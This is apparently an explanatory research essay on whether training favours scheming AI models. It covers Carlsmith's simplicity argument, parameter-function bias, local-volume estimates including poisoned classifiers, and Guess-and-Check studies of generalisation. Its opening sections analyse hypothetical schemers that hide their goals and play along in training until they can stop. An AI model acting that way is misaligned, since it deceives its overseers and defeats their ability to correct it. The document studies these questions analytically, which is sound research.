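According to the simplicity argument, so many goals can motivate a schemer that some of them should be simpler than any goal a non-schemer that scores well in training could have. Carlsmith agrees that this is probably true and estimates how much simpler those goals could be.

His first estimate uses the number of parameters a network needs to store a concept. If a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters to store at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer with a one-parameter goal would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

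A schemer has to understand honesty and reward to perform well in training, so it stores those concepts even if they aren't its goals. A simpler goal therefore saves only some of the extra parameters needed to turn a stored concept into a goal, which Hubinger pictures as a "pointer" to the concept. Carlsmith supposes that a model has $2^{50}$ concepts that could become goals, so a 50-bit address is enough to pick out any of them. If the simplest high-scoring non-schemer goal has an address of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters. This is one twenty-billionth of the model, and Carlsmith concludes that the differences "may be quite small". In the introduction to the full report, Carlsmith guesses that schemers lose substantially more from the extra reasoning they have to do than they gain from a simpler goal.

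Fifty bits is a small share of storage, but under the $2^{-l}$ prior, a goal that is 50 bits simpler is $2^{50}$ times as probable, or about a quadrillion times. Carlsmith is consistent here, because he explicitly declines to assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity. But the small saving shows that simplicity hardly matters only if each bit also makes little difference to the outcome of training. For example, if each extra bit made a goal only 1% less likely, 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of about 1.65.

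Carlsmith also imagines a numbered list of concepts, ordered from easiest to hardest to point at. The goal that the developers specified might be at location 12,634 and the pursuit of reward at 35,364, with some schemer goals among the first 100. Writing down the number $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so we can put a prior on this list by giving the concept at location $n$ a weight proportional to $1/n$. With $2^{50}$ concepts, the first has 2.8% of the probability and the first 100 together have 15%. Half the probability is beyond location 25 million.

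Suppose that every concept except those two would produce a schemer if it became the goal. Both kinds of learner then almost always produce schemers. The simplest-fit learner's schemer has the first concept on the list as its goal, while a sampler's schemer typically has a much more obscure one. If training makes the specified goal so prominent that it moves to the top of the list, the simplest-fit learner produces that goal every time, and the sampler produces it 2.8% of the time.

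These figures assume that the models differ only in their goals. A schemer may also need a longer description to cover the reasoning that leads it from its goal to good behaviour in training. Hubinger argues that this reasoning takes more computation but doesn't make the model more complex, because a schemer can work out what the developers want while it runs, without storing the answer in its weights. Carlsmith thinks the reasoning could need additional parameters. In the list example, the sampler's odds would be even if every schemer needed about 5 extra bits with the specified goal at the top of the list, or about 18 with the original locations. A few dozen extra bits would therefore outweigh the schemers' advantage in both cases.

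Carlsmith has two further doubts, which apply mainly to a learner with a very strong bias towards simplicity. First, if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, such a learner should produce a hydrogen maximiser even when the training was about gold coins, and he finds that hard to believe. Second, the learner would keep simplifying an AI's goal after the AI had started to scheme. An AI that knew this would have less reason to scheme, since playing along in training wouldn't protect its current goal.

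He adds that the usual reason for expecting a preference for simplicity is weaker for goals than for beliefs. Simple theories often do well because many patterns in the world are simple. Unless there are moral facts to discover, there is no "true goal" that favoring simplicity would help training find.

### What the description language changes

A description's length depends on the language it is written in. A program written in one general-purpose programming language can be run in any other by putting a translator in front of it, so switching languages changes every description length by at most a constant, the translator's length. Levin treats this constant as small compared with the strings he considers. These are often huge and describe the relevant part of an environment, including what nobody has observed yet. A constant of 200 bits is 0.0025% of the length of a one-megabyte file.

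Goals may be much shorter than that. Suppose the simplest schemer goal takes 100 bits to describe in some language and the simplest non-schemer goal takes 150, which makes the schemer goal $2^{50}$ times as probable. We can design a second language in which 0 means that non-schemer goal, and every other description is a 1 followed by a description in the first language. The non-schemer goal now takes 1 bit and the schemer goal takes 101, so the non-schemer goal is $2^{100}$ times as probable. A translator back to the first language has to contain the 150-bit description and a few instructions, so the constant is perhaps 200 bits. That is enough to reverse the result, even though every other goal is only one bit longer.

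The choice of language affects the total weight of a class of goals as well as the mode, because the language defines the prior. Describing an agent's interest in novelty by its logarithm moved only the mode, because the prior stayed the same. With a constant of 300 bits, switching languages can change the total weight of a class by a factor of up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$.

The second language is contrived, and one might reply that a reasonable language wouldn't have a one-bit word for a particular goal. Carlsmith notes that different measures of complexity often seem to agree, but he doesn't want to assume that simplicity is an objective property they all measure. Belrose and Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that if a "reasonable" language is one that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then "simple" is just another word for "likely".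 We would then have to know which goals training tends to produce before we could say which are simple.

They also give a parody of the simplicity argument. A network that memorises its training data can do something very simple everywhere else, such as always giving the same answer, so simplicity should favour memorising. Carlsmith replied in the comments that it doesn't seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to a very different function. A description of such a network has to include the right answers for the training examples and a rule for when to switch. A schemer's description likewise has to include whatever it needs to decide when to stop playing along.

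Carlsmith often measures an algorithm's simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses to implement it, which avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language. The network's architecture serves as the language instead, and researchers can test which behaviours an architecture makes simple by drawing its weights at random.

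## Does a random weight setting give random behaviour?

Drawing a network's weights uniformly at random makes some behaviours far more likely than others, because some come from an enormous range of weight settings and others from almost none. In most of the standard networks that researchers have tested, random weights favour simple behaviour, though how strongly depends on the network's design and the size of its weights.

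### Many settings, one behaviour

The parameter-function map takes each weight setting to the behaviour it produces. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define it as the map from a list of weights $\theta$ to the function $f_\theta$ that the network computes with them. The probability of a behaviour $f$ is then the total measure of all the settings that lead to it:

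$$P(f) = \mu\left(\{\theta : f_\theta = f\}\right)$$

A single artificial neuron is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them always output 0 and four always output 1. The other eleven each give a different behaviour, such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1". So a neuron with a random setting ignores its inputs 59% of the time. If we instead chose at random among the 16 possible behaviours, the neuron would ignore its inputs only 12.5% of the time, because only two of those behaviours ignore them.

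Three of the 16 functions never appear. "Output 1 unless both inputs are 1" needs a wider range of weights, for example $w_1 = w_2 = -2$ and $b = 3$. No choice of weights lets a single neuron compute the other two, which are "exactly one input is 1" and its opposite.

Larger networks have more ways to produce the same behaviour. Some weights have no effect, as when Scherlis and Belrose trained a small network to read handwritten digits and found that several pixels were blank in every validation image, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without changing the results. Other weights matter only in combination. A ReLU neuron passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so doubling everything that goes into it and halving the weights on its output leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Directions in which the weights can move without changing the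 network's behaviour are called flat directions.

Symmetry also lets many settings produce the same behaviour. The 40 neurons in a layer can swap places in $40!$ ways, or about $8 \times 10^{47}$, without changing the behaviour. This multiplies the number of settings for nearly every behaviour by the same factor, so it doesn't favour any of them. Some behaviours are more common than others because they constrain the weights less.

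### Which behaviours are common?

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the skew in a network with seven yes/no inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes/no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so a behaviour is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are $2^{128}$ of them, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. They drew up to $10^{10}$ random weight settings and counted how often each behaviour came up. The $r$-th most common behaviour had a probability close to

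$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r}$$

Under this formula, the most common behaviour has a probability of about 1% per draw, compared with $3 \times 10^{-39}$ if all behaviours were equally likely. Roughly the $2^{64}$ most common behaviours, one in $2^{64}$ of the total, account for half of the probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but this is an extrapolation, because a sample of $10^{10}$ is too small to measure probabilities much below $10^{-10}$.

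The common behaviours were simple, in the sense that their 128-digit strings compress well. Theory predicts an upper limit of the form

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. To see where this comes from, imagine listing all the behaviours from most to least common. If the map itself is short to describe, then "number $r$ on the list" is a short description of any behaviour near the top. A common behaviour therefore has to be simple. The limit doesn't guarantee that the map is skewed at all, or that every simple behaviour is common.

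An argument that counts every possible behaviour equally can thus be badly wrong about weight settings. Nearly all of the $2^{128}$ strings could have some dangerous property while the few that most weight settings produce lack it, or the reverse.

### The design of the network matters

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested whether all neural networks share the preference for simplicity. They drew random weights, ran the network on a regular grid of inputs, and looked at the pattern of outputs. With two inputs, this pattern is a greyscale picture. They measured its complexity in three ways, including how well it compresses and how much of it consists of rapid fluctuations. With ReLU neurons, virtually every random network produced a simple pattern, regardless of the number of layers, the number of neurons per layer or the size of the weights.

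With neurons based on tanh (a curve that squashes any number to between −1 and 1) or on sine waves, by contrast, larger weights and more layers made random networks compute much more complicated functions. Teney and colleagues also built a network whose weights directly set the strength of each frequency in the output. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. It could be trained but was practically useless on new data.

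A similar test used an untrained GPT-2, an early language model. For each of 1,000 sequences, the model was given new random weights and one random token (a word or piece of a word), and it generated 100 more tokens. The sequences were relatively simple, though how simple depended on the type of neuron.

Simple behaviour may not be what the developer wants. In another experiment, Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures of digits beside a coloured band, where both the digit and the colour predicted the right answer. The network designs most strongly biased towards simplicity relied on the colour. The same bias could lead a network to learn a crude substitute for an intended goal.

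What counts as simple also depends on the network's design. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study an idealised transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Two of the tasks they consider are FIRST, which means reporting the first digit of a string of zeros and ones, and PARITY, which means reporting whether the number of ones is even. Both are very easy to describe in English, but in both, every input string has at least one digit that would change the answer if flipped. Kövér and colleagues prove that, once strings are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely has many strings for which flipping any single digit leaves the answer unchanged. The settings that compute FIRST or PARITY on strings that long therefore have measure zero, even where they exist. If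 the architecture serves as the description language, then "report the first digit" takes a long description.

The inputs also make a difference. In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) estimated how many weight settings give each error rate in small networks where each weight is −1 or +1. Counting the settings one by one is impractical, because a network with 100 weights has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ of them, which would take over $10^{13}$ years to visit at one per nanosecond. They instead used a random walk that avoids error rates it has already visited often, so that it also reaches rare ones.

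When the two classes of input overlapped, most settings of a single-layer network got about half the answers wrong. When the classes were far apart on opposite sides of the origin, the most common error rates were 0% and 100%. Reversing the sign of every weight reverses every answer, so for each setting that gets everything right, there is another that gets everything wrong. The weights and their distribution were the same in both cases, so the difference in typical behaviour came from the data.

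### When complicated behaviours win on numbers

A typical draw can be complicated even with a strong preference for simplicity, because complicated behaviours far outnumber simple ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, show this by varying the strength of the preference. They again used seven yes/no inputs, but with ten layers of 40 tanh neurons, and drew $10^8$ weight settings from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. As $\sigma_w$ grows, the networks enter a "chaotic" regime, in which each layer magnifies small differences between inputs until similar inputs get unrelated answers.

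With $\sigma_w = 1$, the probability of each behaviour of complexity $K$ fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, while the number of behaviours of that complexity grew as $2^K$. These effects cancel, as they do in the simplicity prior with a growth rate of $g = 1$, so the draws were spread almost evenly over all levels of complexity. Complicated behaviours turned up often, but far less often than if every behaviour had been equally likely.

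Mingard and colleagues estimated that with $\sigma_w = 8$, the simplest behaviours were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average one. Yet nearly all the draws were complicated, so the most probable behaviours were unlike a typical draw, as with the biased coin.

A slightly weaker preference is enough to cause this. Suppose there are $2^K$ behaviours at each complexity $K$ from 0 to 128 bits, and each has a probability proportional to $2^{-0.9K}$. The simplest behaviour is about $5 \times 10^{34}$ times as probable as any one of the most complex. But the total probability at complexity $K$ is proportional to $2^{0.1K}$, which doubles every 10 bits, so half of all draws are within 10 bits of the maximum complexity.

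Mingard and colleagues found a similar shift towards complexity on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, when they raised $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 2. They regard the network with $\sigma_w = 8$ as rather artificial. They also think that much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from inductive biases that the training method adds, which random draws of the weights can't reveal.

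### How much room does one trained network have?

Counting random draws works for a network with 128 possible inputs, but no one will ever draw a trained language model at random. Scherlis and Belrose instead start from the trained network and estimate its local volume, the volume of nearby weight settings that behave almost the same way.

The trained network is the "anchor". To decide whether another weight setting behaves like it, they use relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, between the two networks' predictions, averaged over a set of inputs. Their usual cutoff is 0.01 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At that cutoff, a token drawn from the anchor's predictions is on average about 1% more probable under the anchor than under the other network. The region consists of every setting that one can reach from the anchor in a straight line without crossing the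 cutoff. (Mathematicians call this shape a star domain.)

To measure the region, Scherlis and Belrose choose a random direction $u$ and find the distance $r(u)$ to the edge by binary search. They try a distance, check whether the behaviour is still within the cutoff, and keep halving the interval that must contain the edge. For a network with $n$ weights, the volume is

$$\text{vol} = v_n\, \mathbb{E}_u\left[r(u)^n\right]$$

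where $v_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Some regions have infinite volume in this ordinary sense, because weights on blank pixels can grow forever. Scherlis and Belrose therefore mostly use the Gaussian distribution that sets the starting weights, and the local volume becomes the probability of landing in the region by chance.

They estimate it for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, using 20 passages of text:

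$$\Pr(\text{Pythia 31M}) \approx \frac{1}{10^{3.6 \times 10^8}}$$

This probability is 1 in a number with 360 million zeros. Scherlis and Belrose compare it to randomly picking one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

Any specific trained behaviour is extremely improbable under a random weight setting, so the tiny probability of a well-behaved model is not in itself a reason for pessimism. A version of Pythia trained to insult its users would also have a probability with hundreds of millions of zeros after the decimal point. Likewise, whatever sequence the biased coin produced was extremely improbable.

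Only the ratio between two such numbers can help predict which behaviour we get, and calculating it requires very precise exponents. If one network has a local volume of $10^{-360{,}000{,}000}$ and another has $10^{-359{,}000{,}000}$, the exponents differ by less than 0.3%, but the second region is $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times as large.

The local volume also leaves out copies of the same behaviour elsewhere in parameter space. Reordering the neurons in a layer of 1,000 gives about $10^{2{,}567}$ copies, which would change an exponent of 360 million by less than a thousandth of a percent.

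### Why random directions miss the volume

The formula for the volume is exact, and averaging $r(u)^n$ over random directions gives the right answer in the long run. Scherlis and Belrose explain that in practice the estimate is almost always too small by millions of orders of magnitude, because nearly all of the volume lies in directions that a random choice practically never finds.

Take an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with half of its axes 1 long and the other half 10 long, measured from the centre. A random direction has about half of its squared length along the short axes and half along the long ones. The distance to the edge satisfies

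$$\frac{1}{r^2} = \sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{R_i^2} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1^2} + \frac{1}{10^2}\right) = 0.505$$

where $R_i$ is the length of axis $i$, so $r$ is about 1.4. The short axes nearly decide the answer, because a line leaves the ellipsoid as soon as it has gone too far in the short directions. But the volume is proportional to the product of all the axes. A ball with the same volume has a radius equal to their geometric mean, $\sqrt{1 \times 10}$, or about 3.2. The ratio of the two radii looks harmless until we raise it to the power of the dimension:

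$$\left(\frac{3.162}{1.407}\right)^{1000} \approx 10^{352}$$

An estimate from a typical direction is therefore too small by a factor of about $10^{352}$. Points drawn uniformly from inside the ellipsoid are typically about 7.1 from the centre, five times the distance to the edge in a typical direction, and have 99% of their squared length along the long axes. A random direction is that closely aligned with the long axes only about once in $10^{350}$ tries. Taking more samples hardly helps, since even the best of a million directions would typically reduce the error by only about 50 of its 352 orders of magnitude.

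The errors are nearly always underestimates. The estimate is correct on average and can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it is too high by $m$ or more orders of magnitude is at most one in $10^m$. A larger estimate is therefore almost certainly a better one.

Scherlis and Belrose use this to test an improvement called preconditioning. They choose directions that favour the flatter axes, then correct for this bias. For the ellipsoid, stretching the long axes' share of each direction by a factor of 10 would give the exact volume from a single sample. For real networks, they get a rough guide to flatness from Adam, a popular training method that tracks how steeply the loss changes with each weight. This raised their estimates a lot. Oddly, using the full table of curvatures for the small digit network hardly helped, though using only its diagonal worked well.

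They say it's still unclear how close the improved estimates are to the truth. A rough comparison suggests some caution about the estimate for Pythia. If we stored its 31 million weights with 32 bits each and tossed a fair coin for every bit, the probability of getting exactly the trained network would be about $10^{-3.0 \times 10^8}$. That is far higher than the estimated probability of the whole region around it. The two figures use different measures, so they don't contradict each other. But either the estimate is much too low, or the starting distribution puts very little probability where the trained weights ended up.

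### How the volume shrinks with the cutoff

Pythia's figure also depends on the cutoff of 0.01 nats. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many settings give the same behaviour, describes this dependence near a minimum of the loss. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $c$ of the minimum. For small $c$,

$$V(c) \sim c^\lambda$$

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the exponent $\lambda$ under the name "local learning coefficient" as a measure of a network's complexity. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the full law, which has an extra factor of $(-\log c)^{m-1}$, where $m$ is a positive whole number.

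If the loss rises like a bowl in all $N$ directions, the region has a radius proportional to $\sqrt{c}$, so its volume is proportional to $c^{N/2}$ and $\lambda = N/2$. Flat directions lower $\lambda$ because the region doesn't shrink along them as $c$ falls. Flat directions that cross can also lower $\lambda$. For two weights $a$ and $b$, the loss $a^2 + b^2$ has $\lambda = 1$, but the loss $a^2b^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero, has $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. With both weights between −1 and 1 and $c = 10^{-6}$, the first region has an area of about 0.000003 and the second about 0.03.

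When $\lambda$ is low, fitting the data more precisely rules out relatively few nearby settings, so the network's weights can be less precise. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) relates this to how far a network can be compressed. But $\lambda$ measures only how fast the volume shrinks. Two regions with the same $\lambda$ can have very different volumes, because the law also has a constant factor.

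For Pythia, Scherlis and Belrose found that the local volume shrank roughly as $c^{n/2}$, as it would for a plain bowl. Estimates of $\lambda$ for the training loss are below $n/2$. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes either from their use of KL divergence, which is stricter than the loss, or from the Gaussian measure, which limits how much the flat directions can contribute. At the rate they found, tightening the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.0001 nats would lower Pythia's probability by about another 31 million orders of magnitude, so two networks have to be compared at the same cutoff.

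### Poisoned networks

Scherlis and Belrose made such a comparison with two versions of ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained both on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. For the "poisoned" version, they added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. This version still fitted the ordinary training images but did worse on new ones.

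The poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without preconditioning. This was true even when behaviour was measured only on the ordinary training images, where the two networks perform alike. A smaller volume means a longer description, so the result fits the idea that a network needs extra complexity if it is trained to do well on some images and badly on others.

For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger local volume. Local volume tends to fall as a network learns, and at first the poison mostly slowed learning. The poisoned network's volume dropped below the other's only after about 30,000 steps, around when the losses on the two sets of held-out images began to differ greatly.

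Both volumes are probably underestimates, so the comparison could mislead if one were underestimated much more than the other. The agreement between the two methods makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Scherlis and Belrose hope that local volume can eventually help detect scheming, because they think hidden reasoning would also require extra complexity. They haven't tested that, and the poisoned network was inaccurate, not malicious. A network that had learned a harmful task well, without any special exceptions, might have as large a region as one that had learned a harmless task.

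## Do most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well?

Random weights often produce simple behaviour, but hardly any random network gets all its training examples right. The volume hypothesis is that most of the weight settings that do, measured by volume, are also accurate on new data. If this holds for a task, a developer wouldn't need a training method that favours networks that generalise, because almost any method that finds a perfect fit would work.

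### Guess and Check

The most direct test is to draw a weight setting from the prior, check whether it fits the training data, and repeat until one does. This procedure is called Guess and Check. Let $F$ be the set of settings that fit, $G$ the set that generalise well, and $\mu$ the prior. The chance that the search ends at draw $k$ with a good setting is $(1-\mu(F))^{k-1}\mu(F \cap G)$, and adding this up over every possible $k$ gives

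$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-\mu(F))^{k-1}\,\mu(F \cap G) = \frac{\mu(F \cap G)}{\mu(F)}$$

The right-hand side is the share of the fitting volume that generalises well. Running Guess and Check many times therefore estimates the very ratio that the volume hypothesis is about. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, put this in statistical terms: one run is equivalent to one draw from the posterior, which is the prior conditioned on fitting the data. (When outputs are continuous, "fitting" means having a training loss below a chosen threshold.)

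Guess and Check is too slow to use on all but tiny datasets. If a network's answers were uniformly random, fitting 16 examples with two possible labels would take about 65,000 draws on average, and fitting 32 would take 4.3 billion. Fitting 30 examples with ten labels would take $10^{30}$. Real networks' answers aren't uniformly random, so the true figures differ, but the number of draws still rises very quickly with the number of examples.

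### Why a random fit might be accurate

There is a simple argument that Guess and Check should work with enough data. Suppose the network can represent the true rule exactly, and the settings that do so have a total prior probability of $p$. They all fit the training data, so $\mu(F) \ge p$ whatever the data turn out to be. Now take a bad setting, one that gets more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new examples wrong. It fits $m$ random training examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Averaged over training sets, the bad share of the fitting volume is therefore at most

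$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^m}{p}$$

Suppose $p = 2^{-50}$ and a network counts as bad if it gets more than 10% of new examples wrong. With 373 training examples, the bad share is below 1% on average. With 300, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't rule anything out.

The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a network with far more weights than examples can still generalise under random sampling. The guarantee depends on the prior probability of the true rule, which is high for simple rules if the prior favours simple behaviour. Pakman and colleagues credit this reasoning to Berchenko (2024) and to Buzaglo and colleagues (2024). But if $p$ were as small as the probability that Scherlis and Belrose estimated for Pythia 31M, the guarantee would need about 8 billion examples.

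### The first experiments

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew a network's weights uniformly at random until it had perfect training accuracy, a method called Guess and Check. They reported that its test accuracy was comparable to that of a network trained with SGD. One of their experiments used 16 handwritten digits from two classes.

*Loss Landscapes are all you need* also tests methods that search without gradients, and its slides include comparisons with ten classes and up to 1,000 examples. These results are weaker evidence for the volume hypothesis. Guess and Check samples the perfect fits in proportion to their volume, but a method such as Pattern Search keeps changes that lower the loss, so where it ends depends on where it started and the route it took.

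Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, reached the opposite conclusion. They attributed the earlier result to the experimental protocol, in particular to how Chiang and colleagues initialised the networks and normalised the loss. Normalisation matters because a classifier's loss depends on its confidence as well as its answers. Scaling up all of a network's outputs changes its loss but not its answers, so two networks with the same loss may not be comparable.

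With their own protocol, Peleg and Hein found that random weight settings that fit the training data generalised worse than trained networks. Extra width helped SGD but not Guess and Check, so they attributed the benefit to SGD. Extra depth hurt both methods about equally, which they attributed to the architecture. The depth finding conflicts with a lot of evidence that depth helps, and Alexander and colleagues note that Peleg and Hein hedged it. All of these experiments used two classes and at most 32 training examples, where the argument from the prior guarantees very little.

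### A random walk that counts networks

To go beyond 32 examples, researchers borrowed a physics method, published by David Landau and Fugao Wang in 2001, for counting the states of a material at each energy. Mele and colleagues used it to count weight settings by training error, and Pakman and colleagues counted them by training and test accuracy together.

Their networks have weights of −1 or +1, so volume is a number of settings. Let $g(A, Q)$ be the number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. The Wang-Landau method starts by pretending that every $g(A,Q)$ equals 1 and then corrects these estimates during a random walk through the weight settings:

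1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (typically three to nine) and compute the new accuracies, $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min\left(1,\; g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\right)$, using the current estimates. Otherwise stay put.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by a factor $f$, which starts at $e \approx 2.718$, and add one to the number of visits to that pair.
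4. Once the least-visited pair has at least about 80% of the average number of visits, reset the visit counts and replace $f$ with its square root.

The walk ends when $\ln f$ has fallen to $2^{-17}$, or about 0.000008, so that further visits hardly change the estimates.

The acceptance rule makes the walk visit each setting with a frequency proportional to $1/g$, where $g$ is the estimated number of settings that share its pair of accuracies. If the estimates are right, the walk spends equal time on every pair, because $g \times 1/g = 1$. If an estimate is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and every visit raises the estimate.

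With four weights, for example, we could group the 16 settings by how many weights are +1, giving groups of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. At first the walk spends most of its time in the middle group, which raises that group's estimate and makes the walk less likely to return. The estimates settle when they are in the ratio 1:4:6:4:1. In a real network, the same process moves the walk away from the vast number of settings that perform at chance and into the tiny region of settings that fit the training data perfectly.

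Every step requires running the network on all the training and test images. Pakman and colleagues split the work between four or six walkers that covered overlapping ranges of accuracy and sometimes swapped settings. Even so, the longest computation took 645 hours, or nearly four weeks, with about 970 million steps per walker. To make this feasible, they considered only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a 10-point range around the peak they had found in trial runs. They would have missed a second peak outside that range.

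### Networks as molecules

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied a Wang-Landau walk to a small network that learns to separate two intertwined spirals. The entropy in the title is the logarithm of volume in weight space. Among settings with zero training error, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better.

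Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this to more realistic tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025; final version in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, April 2026). They treated each weight as the position of an atom and the training loss as the system's energy. For small networks they changed one weight at a time, and for larger ones they used a molecular simulation that moved all the weights at once. They then compared the typical network at each level of training loss with the networks that SGD produced at the same loss.

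| Task | Weights | Training examples | Typical fit compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-colour spirals | 116 | 40 | much more accurate |
| House prices | 6,661 | 730 | lower test loss |
| Handwritten digits | 362 | 250 | about 76% accurate, against 68% |
| Photographs of deer and frogs | 43,604 | 2,500 | more accurate |
| Electronic properties of polymers | 38,501 | about 450 | slightly better or equal |

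The typical fits usually generalised better than the trained networks. As a check on the digits result, Yang and colleagues ran an ordinary simulation at low temperature, in which the weights drift at random but tend to stay where the loss is low. Test accuracy climbed slowly towards 76%. It also climbed when they counted only moments when the training loss was between 0.040 and 0.041, so the improvement didn't come from fitting the training data more closely.

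The advantage shrank in wider networks. On a version of the spiral task with 250 training examples, it had disappeared by a width of 1,000, where the network has about a million weights. (This comparison used the Adam training method because SGD did much worse.) The typical fit was still as good as the trained network, so this isn't evidence against the volume hypothesis. But the most striking results come from networks far narrower than those in common use. In the polymer task, most of the learning had already happened in a language model pretrained on about 5 million polymers, and the comparison covered only the small network on top of it.

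Accuracy may also understate the difference between typical and trained networks. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), a follow-up on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock), compares how both kinds of network perform when they have to memorise additional, noisy data. Typical networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, dropped to about 75%.

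### From 30 to 600 training examples

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained why Peleg and Hein found random fits worse than trained networks while Yang and colleagues found them as good or better. They ran their counting method with 30, 300 and 600 training examples on two ten-class image datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). On each dataset they used a base network, one with an extra layer and one with a wider layer. They compared the typical perfect fit with networks trained by SGD and by full gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step.

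For the base network on MNIST, a typical fit to 30 examples had a test accuracy of 28.5%, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 examples, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%, so the gap fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. The table gives this gap for every case.

| Dataset and network | Gradient descent, 30 | 300 | 600 | SGD, 30 | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
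| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

Every gap shrank between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, four of the twelve grew: both gaps for the deeper network on MNIST, and the SGD gaps for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. Three of these grew by about a point or less. The fourth, for gradient descent on the deeper MNIST network, grew by 4.3 points, but the network's accuracy varied by about that much between training runs. So these increases don't show that the trend reverses, although they leave unclear how far it continues.

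A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. The base network's typical fit to 30 MNIST examples made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and its typical fit to 600 made 2.2 times as many. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell on Fashion-MNIST. Whether gradient descent is losing its advantage on MNIST therefore depends on whether we measure the gap in percentage points or the ratio of errors.

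The amount of data can't fully explain the earlier disagreement either. Pakman and colleagues place the work of Yang and colleagues in a "high sample regime", but the spiral networks were trained on only 40 examples in two classes, barely more than the 32 in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Typical fits still beat SGD by a wide margin. The spiral networks were tiny and took just two coordinates as input, so network size and the type of task probably matter too.

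Test accuracy also concentrates among the settings that fit the training data perfectly. For every network and dataset tested, the number of these settings falls off steeply on both sides of the most common accuracy, and more steeply with more training data. A random perfect fit of the base network to the 600 MNIST examples will almost certainly have about 75% test accuracy. Practically all such fits therefore generalise well if that means at least 65% accuracy, but practically none do if it means at least 85%. The average score of a goal with 10,000 coordinates shows the same all-or-nothing pattern.

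### Width and depth in a case with proofs

Alexander and colleagues prove two results about what happens as networks grow without limit, which simulations can't show. The results are for matrix factorisation, a simplified kind of network that theorists often use as a test case.

The task is to recover a grid of numbers, a matrix, from too few measurements, each of which is a weighted sum of its entries. This is only possible if the matrix has some structure, and here the structure is low rank. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the top row of a $2 \times 2$ matrix of rank one is (2, 4) and the bottom row starts with 3, the missing entry has to be 6. Without the assumption about rank it could be anything. The network represents its guess as a product of $d$ weight matrices:

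$$W = W_d\,\sigma(W_{d-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1)\cdots)$$

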